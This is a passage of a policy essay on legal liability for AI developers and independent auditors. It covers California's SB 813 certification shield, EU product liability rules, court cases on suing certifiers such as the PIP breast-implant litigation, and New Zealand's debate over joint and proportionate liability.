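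Protecting developers from misuse claims would still remove an important incentive to maintain safeguards. Ball's own list of desirable safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick into ignoring their rules, both of which mainly prevent misuse. The private bodies' standards would have to replace the incentive that lawsuits provide.

Supporters of SB 813 made similar arguments. The bill's original findings, which CalMatters reproduces, predicted that lower litigation risk would encourage investment and that certification would start a "race to the top". Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that certified companies would still face some risk, but that the overall system would be safer than the industry standard. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill's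 voluntary approach but urged caution about who would do the certifying.

Protection from liability could also give developers some certainty. Like auditors, developers cannot be sure in advance which tests a court will expect, and a certificate with legal force would settle that before release. The benefit to the public would then depend on whether the certifier had required the right tests.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

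On 26 March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote SB 813 so that the state's attorney general would designate private organisations, the forerunners of IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. If a product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

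The shield was much wider than the one Ball proposed. It covered the product's own mistakes as well as customers' misuse, and it was not limited to developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 29 April, described the result as "near total immunity". The staff imagined a company that notices serious problems with certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the developer liable, and Ana would also have lost her case.

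The committee's staff argued that the threat of lawsuits keeps developers looking for new dangers after a product's release. With a liability shield, a developer would have little reason to do more than its certificate required. A company that used a certified product might even avoid investigating it, because it could hardly be guilty of intentional misconduct if it knew nothing. The staff also feared that certifiers would compete by lowering their standards, and the bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was to revoke its designation. Fathom had told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers.

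The strongest opposition to the shield came from people who represent claimants and consumers. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already treat compliance with good standards as a sign of care, and that injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards were poor. These lawyers earn their living from such claims, but three advocacy groups for consumers and children also asked legislators to remove the shield. The business groups that the committee quoted objected to other things. The California Chamber of Commerce found the criteria vague and doubted the attorney general's expertise, and the trade association TechNet preferred existing international standards.

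McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which would protect only developers. Admissible contrary evidence could overcome the presumption, so Ana could have rebutted it with the ignored reports. The change would have left developers with little protection at trial, except perhaps against claimants who could not obtain internal records. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none.

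The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025. According to an estimate attributed to that committee, the presumption could encourage lawsuits and make trials more complex, with staff costs of about $10,500 for each day in court. In October Freedman told Axios that a new version would offer a different kind of legal protection. On 5 January 2026 McNerney removed the presumption without replacing it.

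The legislature's published analyses don't explain why the shield was removed, so it is unclear who asked for the change. Consumer groups and lawyers for injured people had pressed hardest for it, and the cost to the courts may also have been a factor. By July, neither the lawyers nor the three advocacy groups were registered as opponents, which suggests that the shield had been their main objection. Its removal took away developers' clearest reason to volunteer for certification. A Senate floor analysis from January quotes TechNet's complaint that the new version "lacks clear incentives".

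The current clause dates from July 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among amendments that McNerney accepted "to address further stakeholder feedback", but does not identify the stakeholder. The clause resembles what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do.

### What the enacted clause does

Under section 8898.4(b) of the text on GovBuddy, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. A court can consider the audit but need not accept its conclusion. The clause applies to developers and to companies that modify or use AI, and it covers any kind of harm, whereas the 2025 versions covered only injury and property damage.

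The clause covers any audit, whatever its result. If an auditor had warned Ana's developer about medicine combinations and the developer had released the product unchanged, her lawyer could use the audit against the developer. This makes the clause fairer than protection from liability, but a developer that expects an unfavourable result might prefer not to commission an audit.

The clause does not specify which version of a model the audit must have covered. The 2025 versions of the clause required a valid certificate at the time of the injury. That test was clear but poorly suited to a product that changes weekly. A court can now give less weight to an audit of a version the developer has since replaced, provided someone can explain what changed.

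The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the law gives weight in court to standards it does not define, and that courts could come to expect voluntary audits. The law partly addresses this by not requiring anyone to hire an IVO and not making anyone liable solely for failing to meet a standard. But the word "solely" leaves room for a claimant's lawyer to argue that a careful company would have commissioned an audit, as its competitors had. The objection has some force, although the expectation of an audit might also be a useful incentive in a voluntary scheme.

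The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Courts will then apply the clause alongside another California law, AB 316, in force since the start of 2026. According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, AB 316 stops a business from escaping liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Ana's developer could defend its own conduct, but could not blame the product for acting on its own.

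### Expected damages with and without a shield

A hypothetical example shows how legal protection changes what a developer wants from a certifier. Suppose a product injures ten people a year, each of whom loses $1 million, and 40% of them win full damages. The developer expects to pay $4 million a year. Extra safety testing would cost $1.5 million a year and prevent five of the injuries, saving $2 million in damages, so the developer would pay for it even if no certifier required it.

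Now suppose a certificate costs $500,000 a year and provides a defence that defeats all but 2% of claims. A strict certifier requires the extra testing and a lenient one does not. The last row of the table shows the effect if the certificate is instead only evidence, which lowers claimants' chance of winning from 40% to 36%.

| | Injuries a year | Developer's yearly cost ($ million) | Victims' uncompensated losses ($ million) |
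|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, with testing | 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Defence, strict certifier | 5 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Defence, lenient certifier | 10 | 0.7 | 9.8 |
| Mere evidence, with testing | 5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The lenient certifier saves the developer $1.4 million a year compared with the strict one. It could charge nearly $1.9 million for its certificate and still be the cheaper choice. Without the defence, it could not offer a comparable saving, because the developer would already have good reason to do the testing. The defence creates a demand for easy certificates, and the number of injuries doubles if a certifier meets that demand.

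Ball's trade works better where few injured people would win lawsuits. If only 25% won, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million in damages. Testing would reduce that by $1.25 million, which is less than the testing costs, so the developer would not test. But if every certifier were strict, the developer could cut its total cost to $2.1 million by testing and buying a certificate. Injuries would fall from ten to five, and victims' uncompensated losses would fall from $7.5 million to $4.9 million, even though almost none of the victims could win a lawsuit.

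On these figures, the trade improves safety only if injured people win between about 21% and 30% of the time. Below that range, the developer has too little to fear from lawsuits to do the testing in exchange for protection, and above it, the developer would do the testing anyway. Real cases against AI developers might fall inside the range, since it is hard to prove what went wrong inside a model, but nobody has enough experience with such cases to know.

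The gain also disappears if even one lenient certifier is available, because the developer would again choose the option that costs $0.7 million. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the 2025 bill let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation. However, the bill protected any product that had a certificate at the time of the injury, so revoking the designation later would not have restored the claims of people already injured.

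Inspectors often favour clients who can choose them, so a legislature should not offer strong protection from liability until someone other than the developer picks the certifier and a second inspector rechecks some of the certifier's work. Even then, the legislature could limit protection to the risks and model version that the certifier tested, and end it once the developer learns of a problem. Under those limits, Ana's claim would survive for two separate reasons.

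The clause California enacted avoids most of the danger but gives developers little reason to seek a certificate voluntarily. In the table, a developer whose certificate counts only as evidence pays $300,000 a year more than one that does the same testing without a certificate. Customers, insurers or a legal requirement would have to supply the incentive.

### Rules that keep the developer liable

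The European Union keeps producers liable whether or not a certifier approved their products. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. In the EU, Ana would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the developer was careless. If she had a plausible case, a court could order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology made proof excessively difficult and she showed that a defect or its link to her injury was likely, the court could presume it.

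A certificate from a notified body does not excuse the producer under these rules. Courts consider safety requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, so evidence of meeting them may help the developer. If the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes a defect. A producer can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update, and a certificate issued at launch would help little against such a claim.

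Producers can avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. An audit that missed the defect is not enough to prove this, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered it. Ana's developer would fail the test because people had already reported the mistake.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not pure economic loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose only loss is financial therefore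 generally depend on national law. In April 2025 the staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee quoted European scholars who, writing about the abandoned proposal, argued that AI cannot be safe without liability for AI.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If a hospital used an AI agent to manage appointments and the agent broke into another company's computers, that company could claim against the developer. Ana might not benefit, because she was using the product herself.

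The draft and Ball's proposal deal with different harms, so a legislature could combine them. Certified developers would then be protected when customers misused their models, but would stay liable for harm the models caused without anyone intending it. Courts would have to decide which rule applied when a customer's reckless instruction led a model to do something that neither the customer nor the developer wanted.

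## Deciding whether injured people can sue the certifier

Ana might also want to sue the auditor, which never tested the product's advice on combining medicines. That claim would matter most if the developer had a legal defence or had run out of money. But the auditor's contract was with the developer, and a contract normally gives rights only to the people who made it, so Ana would have to persuade a court that the auditor owed her a duty of care. Courts have faced the same question in cases about fire extinguishers, aircraft, breast implants, ships, company accounts and houses. They find a duty more readily when the claimant was injured than when the claimant only lost money.

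### Injured people

In *Hempstead v General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), people injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters' Laboratories, a testing organisation that had approved the design for the manufacturer. Underwriters' Laboratories had no contract with them, but a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss the claim before trial. The court reasoned that a body that takes on safety testing must test with reasonable care to protect the product's users.

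The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, gives the general rule in section 324A. The rule covers anyone who provides a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. A careless provider is liable for physical harm to those people in any of three situations:

- the carelessness increased the danger
- the provider had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third parties
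- the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the service

The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Perrett v Collins* (1998). A passenger was injured when a home-built light aircraft crashed after an inspector from a flying association had certified it as fit to fly. The court held that both the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. The passenger could not have checked the aircraft, and it could not lawfully have flown without the certificate.

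The largest test of this question involved breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a notified body's approval to sell in the EU and hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and its implant design in 2004, on the understanding that PIP was using silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had filled many implants with a different gel, and the company went into liquidation that month. The substitute gel could cause inflammation, the implants were prone to rupture early, and health authorities advised women to have them removed. PIP's insurance paid about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, so victims looked for someone who could pay more.

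The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) was the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the finding of fault. The evidence came from PIP's purchasing records. Its orders for the approved gel fell sharply from 2002, and it bought none in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP concealed its purchases of unapproved gel but never falsified its records of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009.

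TÜV Rheinland argued that matching gel orders to implants was a complex accounting exercise that nobody could expect of an auditor without some sign of trouble. The judges considered the missing orders such a sign, and enough to justify a surprise visit. That visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The auditors could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

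TÜV Rheinland points out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that French criminal courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. The civil courts did not treat that as an excuse. An AI auditor deceived by a developer could be in the same position. If the developer's computing bills were far too large for the models it had disclosed, the auditor would have a warning much like the missing gel orders.

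The date of the first warning decides which victims can recover damages. The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began, and the Cour de cassation overturned that part of the judgment as contradictory. In another ruling the same day, it rejected a Paris judgment that had started liability as late as September 2006, although the records already showed too little gel by 2004. It sent the disputes to an appeal court in Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) cites two further French rulings, from January and June 2024, that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or specially prompted inspections.

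German patients have had less success. A patient named Schmitt sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong gel. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once evidence suggests that a device may break the rules. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dismissed Schmitt's appeal that June, according to the case history attached to an earlier ruling, *VII ZR 36/14* (2016).

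German law gives injured people two main ways to sue a certifier. A patient can argue that the certifier's contract also protected her, or that the certifier broke a law intended to protect people like her. In *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof rejected the first argument for women with PIP implants, which left them the second. French claimants could rely on a broader rule, under which anyone whose fault causes harm must repair it. Distributors of the implants could also use that rule to claim their commercial losses.

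### Lost cargo

In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a ship carrying metal ores, developed cracks in its hull. A surveyor from a classification society, one of the private bodies that certify ships as seaworthy, first called for permanent repairs but then accepted temporary welding. The welding failed, and the ship sank with cargo worth about $6.2 million. International rules capped the shipowner's liability based on the ship's size, so the cargo owners settled with the shipowner for $500,000 and sued the classification society for the rest.

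The House of Lords rejected the claim in 1995 by four judges to one. It assumed, without deciding, that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable. But international rules already divided the risks of sea transport between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. The majority feared that a claim against the society would upset that division, add another layer of insurance and make societies reluctant to survey damaged ships. The cargo owners also had not relied on the survey, because they had not known about it.

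The cargo owners' loss was physical, so the case shows that physical damage alone does not guarantee a duty. The judges in *Perrett* distinguished it because a passenger had been injured, whereas the cargo owners had suffered a commercial loss that traders could insure. Most people harmed by an AI system would be more like the passenger. A company whose data an AI agent deletes is closer to the cargo owners, especially if its contract with the developer limits what it can claim.

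### Company accounts

*Ultramares Corporation v Touche* (1931) is the classic American case on certifiers and financial loss. The accountants at Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company, and gave it 32 copies to show to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, partly because managers had invented sales, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares relied on the balance sheet to lend the company money and lost heavily when it collapsed.

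New York's highest court held that the accountants did not owe Ultramares a duty of care. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indefinite time to an indeterminate class". One careless mistake in a balance sheet could lead to claims from any number of lenders, for any amount. But the accountants would still be liable for fraud if they had certified something without genuinely believing it, and Cardozo wrote that gross negligence could be evidence of fraud. The court ordered a new trial of the fraud claim.

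California's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992), a case about investors who had lost money in the computer maker Osborne. The court held that a careless auditor is liable to its client and, for misstatements, to people it specifically intended to influence. It pointed out that the company writes its own accounts and the auditor only checks them. Investors could also make their own inquiries or negotiate for protection. The judges doubted that wider liability would produce better audits.

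An AI auditor's report could reach many more people than 32 copies of a balance sheet, because Illinois requires developers to publish a summary. Thousands of businesses might buy an AI system after reading the summary. If they could all sue the auditor for lost profits, one careless sentence could cost the auditor more than it would ever earn.

### Buyers of defective houses

The fear of unlimited claims is weaker for houses, because a certificate covers one building that passes from one owner to the next, and the loss is usually the cost of one set of repairs. Courts have still disagreed about whether a certifier owes later buyers a duty of care. New Zealand's courts held that it does. In *Moorabool Shire Council v Taitapanui* (2006), the Court of Appeal in the Australian state of Victoria held that a surveyor who carelessly issued a building permit for a house owed a duty to people who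 later bought it. Australia's High Court had held in 1995 that a builder owed later buyers such a duty, and the Victorian court extended this to surveyors. According to *Professionals' duties of care to subsequent purchasers of commercial buildings* (2009), one judge's reasoning suggested that engineers and designers might owe similar duties.

A Victorian tribunal later applied the same approach to a private certifier. The roof of some adjoining homes in Melbourne sloped less than one degree, when the minimum was five, and water got in. Colin Biggers & Paisley's *Private building surveyors seen as easier target for claims than the builder* reports that in 2012 the tribunal held the certifier liable to the owners, although the builder was mainly at fault.

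New South Wales reached the opposite result in *Ku-ring-gai Council v Chan* (2017). An owner who had renovated his own house in Sydney hired the council, which competed with private firms for certification work, and the council issued the certificate that let people live there. Muellers' *Building Defects Certifier Liable* (2016) explains that the buyers, Ms Chan and Mr Cox, knew of some defects when they bought the house. They discovered serious structural faults after moving in. *Principal Certifying Authority found liable in negligence to purchaser of dwelling* (Andrews 2015) describes the buyers' initial win against the council.

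The state's Court of Appeal reversed that decision. According to LSJ's *Court of Appeal finds certifiers do not owe duty of care*, it held that the certifier was not responsible for certifying that the house was free of hidden defects or matched the approved plans. Mondaq's *Limelight issue no 74 PCAs and building defects in NSW* describes the certifier's job as regulatory and says the buyers could protect themselves when they negotiated the purchase. State law also gave them warranties as home buyers. Wotton Kearney's *Ku-ring-gai Council v Chan [2017] NSWCA 226* concludes that certifiers in the state will owe later buyers a duty only if they specifically undertake to supervise compliance.

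The two Australian cases differ partly because the law changed between them. In 2014 the High Court refused to make a builder liable to the owners of a block of serviced apartments, and it emphasised the question of whether claimants could have protected themselves by contract. A buyer who can negotiate is not "vulnerable" in this legal sense. The test seems unrealistic for faults that no buyer could see, and a seller who renovated the house himself may not have the money to honour a warranty.

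Even in New South Wales, a certifier who knew of a defect could face a greater risk of liability. Mondaq's *Residential focus* (2017), published shortly before the appeal in *Chan*, reported a case in which a certifier signed a final certificate knowing that important soundproofing work was unfinished. The court held that he owed the apartment owners a duty because he had put them in a vulnerable position.

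In England, the owners of flats at Herons Court, in Hertfordshire, relied on a statute instead of negligence. They alleged that defects in fire safety, ventilation and other work would cost just under £3 million to repair, and sued the developer, builder, warranty provider and private inspector. The Defective Premises Act 1972 imposes a duty on anyone who takes on work "for or in connection with the provision of a dwelling". In *Lessees & Man Co of Herons Crt v Heronslea Ltd & Ors* (2019), the Court of Appeal dismissed the claim against the inspector before trial. The court reasoned that the Act covered people who help to create a home, such as builders and architects, but that an inspector had the "essentially negative" role of checking that nobody broke the rules. The inspector could refuse a certificate but could not order changes.

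The judges also relied on *Murphy*, the 1990 decision that freed English councils from such claims, and saw no relevant difference between a council's inspector and a private one. But several judges in *Murphy* had objected to making the public pay for private losses, and that objection is weak when the defendant is a private firm that charges for its work and must carry insurance. *Herons Court* is better explained by the judges' wish to leave the decision to Parliament. In 1984 Parliament had written a rule allowing people to sue for breaches of the building regulations, but 35 years later ministers had still not brought it into force, except for the power to make further rules.

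### Reliance and unlimited claims

Injured people have often won without having relied on the certificate. A passenger need not have read the aircraft's certificate, and few women with PIP implants would have known who had audited the factory. Reliance matters much more in claims for financial loss, because requiring it limits the number of people who can sue. Under *Bily*, for example, an AI auditor that prepared a report to persuade a particular hospital to buy a system would be liable to that hospital for a careless statement in the report, but probably not to other hospitals that found it online.

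The number of victims does not by itself defeat an injury claim. TÜV Rheinland faced about 8,500 opponents in the French breast implant case. In February 2023, Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* reported awards to 13 women averaging €16,555. At that average, 8,500 claims would cost about €141 million. French judges did not deny the women a claim because of a bill that size. According to Euronews (2021), however, TÜV Rheinland's lawyer suggested that the company had become a scapegoat because it was solvent.

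Certifiers may also pay to avoid a trial when the law is unclear. In a dispute about a warehouse with a sinking floor, the private certifier and its employee settled with the buyer for A$100,000, according to the Supreme Court of Queensland's *Actron Investments Queensland Pty Limited v D.D.S Project Management Pty Ltd* (2016). A small AI auditor might prefer a clear rule, even one that sometimes made it liable, over years of uncertainty.

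### What the AI laws leave open

The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance for their assessments unless a member state takes on the liability. It does not specify who can claim. The revised Product Liability Directive does not cover certifiers, so national law will decide these claims, and a patient may be able to sue a notified body more easily in France than in Germany. After the PIP scandal, the EU required unannounced audits of medical-device makers at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits but does not specify that any must be unannounced.

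California's two laws appear to let the courts decide whether injured people can sue an auditor. SB 813's clause on audits as evidence does not define an auditor's duty to the injured person. An auditor that lost its designation or its place on the register would be punished, but the penalty would not compensate anyone.

Ana could rely on section 324A, which California's courts follow. She would first have to show what the auditor had undertaken to do. If the auditor stated in its report that it had not examined medical advice, she would probably lose, because it had never agreed to protect her from that danger. If it described the product as safe for patients, her case would be much stronger. An auditor therefore also protects itself when it lists its tests in the certificate.

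She would then have to fit one of the three situations in section 324A. An auditor that overlooks a danger does not obviously increase it, and the developer keeps its duty to make a safe product, which leaves reliance. Ana could argue that she chose the product because of the certificate, or that the developer released it because the auditor had approved it. The second argument is weak here because the developer already knew about the mistake. It would be stronger if the developer had found nothing wrong and trusted the auditor to catch what it had missed.

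The Illinois Act also appears not to settle whether an auditor is liable to injured people. Since 1986, Illinois law has generally protected accountants from claims by people who are not their clients, unless the accountant committed fraud or knew that a main purpose of the work was to benefit or influence the claimant. An AI auditor that is not a licensed accountant cannot count on that protection.

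### Whether to protect AI auditors

Supporters of protection argue that few firms will audit frontier AI if one mistake can cost them far more than their fee. Firms that did might insist on vague conclusions or avoid the developers whose systems most need checking, much as the judges in *The Nicholas H* feared that classification societies would avoid damaged ships. To increase the number of auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors", among other measures. These would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, but would have to avoid leaving a "liability gap".

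Opponents argue that an auditor who cannot be sued has less reason to be careful, particularly if the developer chooses the auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one set of tests costs an auditor $60,000, and that skipping them adds half a percentage point to the chance that a product injures people who then win $20 million from the auditor. The table shows what skipping the tests would cost the auditor on average under different rules.

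| Rule | Average cost of skipping the tests | Cheaper choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Liable for any negligence, able to pay in full | $100,000 | Run the tests |
| Liable for any negligence, but with only $2 million and no insurance | $10,000 | Skip them |
| Liability capped at $5 million | $25,000 | Skip them |
| Liable only for gross negligence, which courts find in half of such cases | $50,000 | Skip them |
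| Full immunity | $0 | Skip them |

Liability improves the audit only in the first row of the table. This supports the case for protecting certifiers from lawsuits, because small auditors would be in the second row anyway. But the table leaves out reputation, back-checks and the risk of losing a licence. Strict supervision could make up for weak liability, although New Zealand's supervisors were slow to act against certifiers they doubted.

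A cap lets an auditor and its insurer know the most they could have to pay. In this example, the cap would have to exceed $12 million to make the tests worthwhile. A legislature that set it at a few times the audit fee could easily end up below that figure, even though such a cap might seem generous. Capping one party's liability also leads claimants to sue others, as the shipowner's limit did in the *Nicholas H* case.

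Limiting liability to gross negligence, meaning a very serious lack of care, would suit a field where experts still disagree about which tests to run. An auditor would not have to pay just because a jury later preferred a different method. It would still be liable for signing off on tests it never ran or ignoring an obvious warning. But in a case like PIP, a court might well call the auditors' failure to notice the missing gel orders ordinary carelessness, even though their absence was obvious in hindsight. The victims would then get nothing from the only solvent defendant.

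A statute could instead define the duty and state who can claim, for which losses and under what conditions. In 2020 New South Wales responded to its defective buildings with a law that lets owners claim economic loss from people who carry out construction work. Mondaq's *Who carries the can when construction goes wrong* explains that this includes people who supervise the work or have substantive control over it, which describes a builder much better than a certifier. Lawmakers who want AI auditors to be liable should name them expressly, because the flat-owners at Herons Court lost their case over a phrase that did not clearly include inspectors.

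The case for protecting AI auditors from lawsuits is strongest where the developer remains fully liable and can pay, because Ana would lose little if she could not sue the auditor. It is weakest where a certificate also protects the developer, because she might have nobody to sue. A legislature should therefore not protect both from liability for the same harm. It should also take into account that small developers may close, as PIP did.

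A reasonable statute would make auditors owe ordinary care to people who are physically injured, if the audit covered the risk and the model version involved. It would require auditors to follow up warning signs, as the EU court required of notified bodies. Only the client and the people named in the report could sue for financial loss. Individual employees could be exempt unless they acted dishonestly, so that fear of financial ruin doesn't keep experts out of the work. If auditors still could not get insurance, the legislature could cap their liability, taking the cost of careful testing into account and reviewing the cap as claims came in.

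## Dividing a loss among several parties at fault

An AI auditor that a court finds careless will rarely be the only party at fault. The developer built the system, and a customer may have misused it. The court must decide how much each pays and who bears the loss if one of them can't pay. New Zealand's builders, designers and councils have argued about this for almost thirty years, and in 2026 the government introduced a bill that would replace the long-standing rule with the opposite one.

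### One repair bill under two rules

Suppose a building needs $1,000,000 of repairs. A court finds the builder 60% at fault, the designer 20%, and the council 20% for inspecting carelessly. The owner did nothing wrong. The builder and the designer are both bankrupt and uninsured.

Under joint and several liability, the council pays the whole $1,000,000: its own $200,000 share and the $800,000 that the other two owe, which it has a right to reclaim but cannot recover. Under proportionate liability, the council pays only its $200,000 share, and the owner bears the remaining $800,000.

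| Who can pay | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Council pays $200,000; owner bears nothing | Council pays $200,000; owner bears nothing |
| Designer and council | Council pays $500,000; owner bears nothing | Council pays $200,000; owner bears $600,000 |
| Council only | Council pays $1,000,000; owner bears nothing | Council pays $200,000; owner bears $800,000 |

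The middle row assumes that the designer and the council are equally to blame and so split the builder's share equally. The rules give different results only when one of the parties cannot pay, which often happens in construction.

### Who should carry the missing share

New Zealand's Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has studied the question twice. In 1998 it found no compelling case for dropping joint and several liability. According to MBIE, the Commission reasoned that damages measure the harm to the victim, not how badly each wrongdoer behaved. On that view, the percentages in the example compare the parties' blame, not how much of the damage each caused. If a careful inspection would have caught the fault in time, the council's carelessness was a cause of the whole $1,000,000 loss, even though the builder was careless too. The Commission also rejected a compromise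 between the two rules as too great a change in the law.

The leaky homes produced many cases with several defendants, so in 2011 the government asked the Commission to reconsider the question. Its 2014 report reached the same conclusion. The Commission argued that a party at fault should bear the missing share before a blameless owner does, and that complaints of unfairness were overstated because nobody pays until a court finds that they helped cause the loss. It also noticed that people's views on the fairest rule mostly depended on whether they expected to sue or be sued.

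Councils reply that a party with a minor role can end up paying for everyone. Chris Penk, then the building minister, put it more strongly in the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026), saying that councils had been "footing the bill for defects they did not cause". That overstates the case, since a council that inspected carefully owes nothing. But the Commission's contrast between a wrongdoer and an innocent owner is also too simple, because the ratepayers who fund a careless council were not careless themselves. Still, they can spread $800,000 across a whole district, which a household cannot do. I think that favours the owner, at least for homes. It matters less when the owner is a commercial investor who could have insured the building or invested in several.

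In 2014 the Commission proposed a compromise with the councils. It recommended capping their liability in case of another disaster like the leaky homes, and asked officials to develop a guarantee scheme for houses if one was feasible. Under a $500,000 cap, for example, the owner in the example above would bear the other half of the loss. Most written submissions on a cap in 2019 opposed it, and the government eventually decided against one. MBIE argued that a low cap would let councils escape the cost of their own mistakes, while a high one would change nothing. It also thought a cap would help the worst inspectors most, since careful councils seldom face large claims.

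### Whether the rule changes how councils behave

The councils' other argument is that joint and several liability makes them slow and defensive. To take an invented example of how that could happen, suppose a council can demand an extra expert report before it approves a plan. The report would cost the applicant $30,000 in fees and delay, cost the council $5,000 in staff time, and cut the chance of the $1,000,000 defect by two percentage points. On average it would prevent $20,000 of damage at a total cost of $35,000, so it isn't worth having. But a council that expects to be the only solvent defendant would save $20,000 on average by spending $5,000, so it would demand the report. Under proportionate liability it would save only $4,000, so it would not demand it.

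Now suppose that the same report costs the applicant only $8,000. It is worth having, because $13,000 of total spending prevents $20,000 of damage. Under proportionate liability the council still saves only $4,000 by asking for the report, and still does not ask for it. The council's choice doesn't depend on what the applicant pays, so switching to proportionate liability would remove useful checks along with wasteful ones. We would need evidence to know whether the checks councils were making were mostly useful or mostly wasteful.

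The evidence that liability made councils too cautious is thin, and MBIE could not find concrete examples. Some councils told it that they feared being the only defendant left to pay, while others said that liability did not drive their decisions. Some people in the industry welcomed the extra scrutiny because they thought councils had been too lax before the leaks. Councils also had other reasons to be cautious, including new accreditation requirements, poor applications and trouble getting insurance. MBIE was defending the existing rule at the time, so it had little reason to search hard for evidence against it.

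Its figures on speed do not show that the liability rule caused delays either. Between March and September 2021, when demand was at a record high, councils took 14 working days on average to process a building consent, within the legal limit of 20. About a quarter of councils fell far short of meeting that limit. All of them worked under the same liability rule, so the gap between fast and slow councils must have another cause, such as workload or staffing. The rule could still have slowed all of them equally.

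MBIE also pointed to a 2020 World Bank ranking of how easily builders can get permits. New Zealand came 7th, ahead of Australia (11th), the United Kingdom (23rd) and the United States (24th), which all treat liability differently. I would give this little weight because countries differ in far more than their liability rules, and the World Bank abandoned the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data.

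In New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026), given in September, the new building minister, who wanted to change joint and several liability, called it a "handbrake" that leads people to manage their exposure to lawsuits instead of the risk itself. The speech also reported that councils and other consent authorities had completed 97.8% of about 87,000 inspections within three working days in the June quarter, mostly on the same day. Joint and several liability still applied then, and the government had set targets for inspection times a year earlier. The figures suggest that a target can speed up a council without any change to liability, though they do not rule out needless demands for paperwork at the planning stage.

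The Law Commission also looked for evidence that proportionate liability produces better behaviour and found nothing sound. It heard anecdotal evidence that cases under that rule often take longer and cost more for both sides, because the court has to work out the share of everyone involved, including parties who have vanished.

### What a switch would have cost owners

Sapere, a consultancy that MBIE commissioned to estimate the cost of the existing rule, put councils' negligence costs at about $1.1 billion between 2008 and 2018, when leaky-home cases were at their peak. About $332 million of that covered the shares of absent parties. The remaining 70% or so was for the councils' own fault, and they would still have paid it under proportionate liability.

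Homeowners still had an estimated shortfall of $458 million, or 10% of the value of the claims Sapere studied. If proportionate liability had also shifted the $332 million to them, their shortfall would have reached $790 million, or about 17% of the claims. This assumes that people would have sued and settled in the same way under either rule, which may not be true. All these sums are imprecise because Sapere worked from cases that went before the courts, and it estimated that only about 5% of disputes get that far.

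MBIE called the $1.1 billion relatively small compared with the $75 billion of building work that councils approved in the same decade. The comparison is loose because many of the claims concerned houses from the 1990s. The share of residential consents that led to a formal dispute, about 2.5%, is more useful. If 5% of those disputes reached court, a council officer deciding on a consent faced a roughly one in 800 chance that it would end in court.

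### The Lacrosse shares

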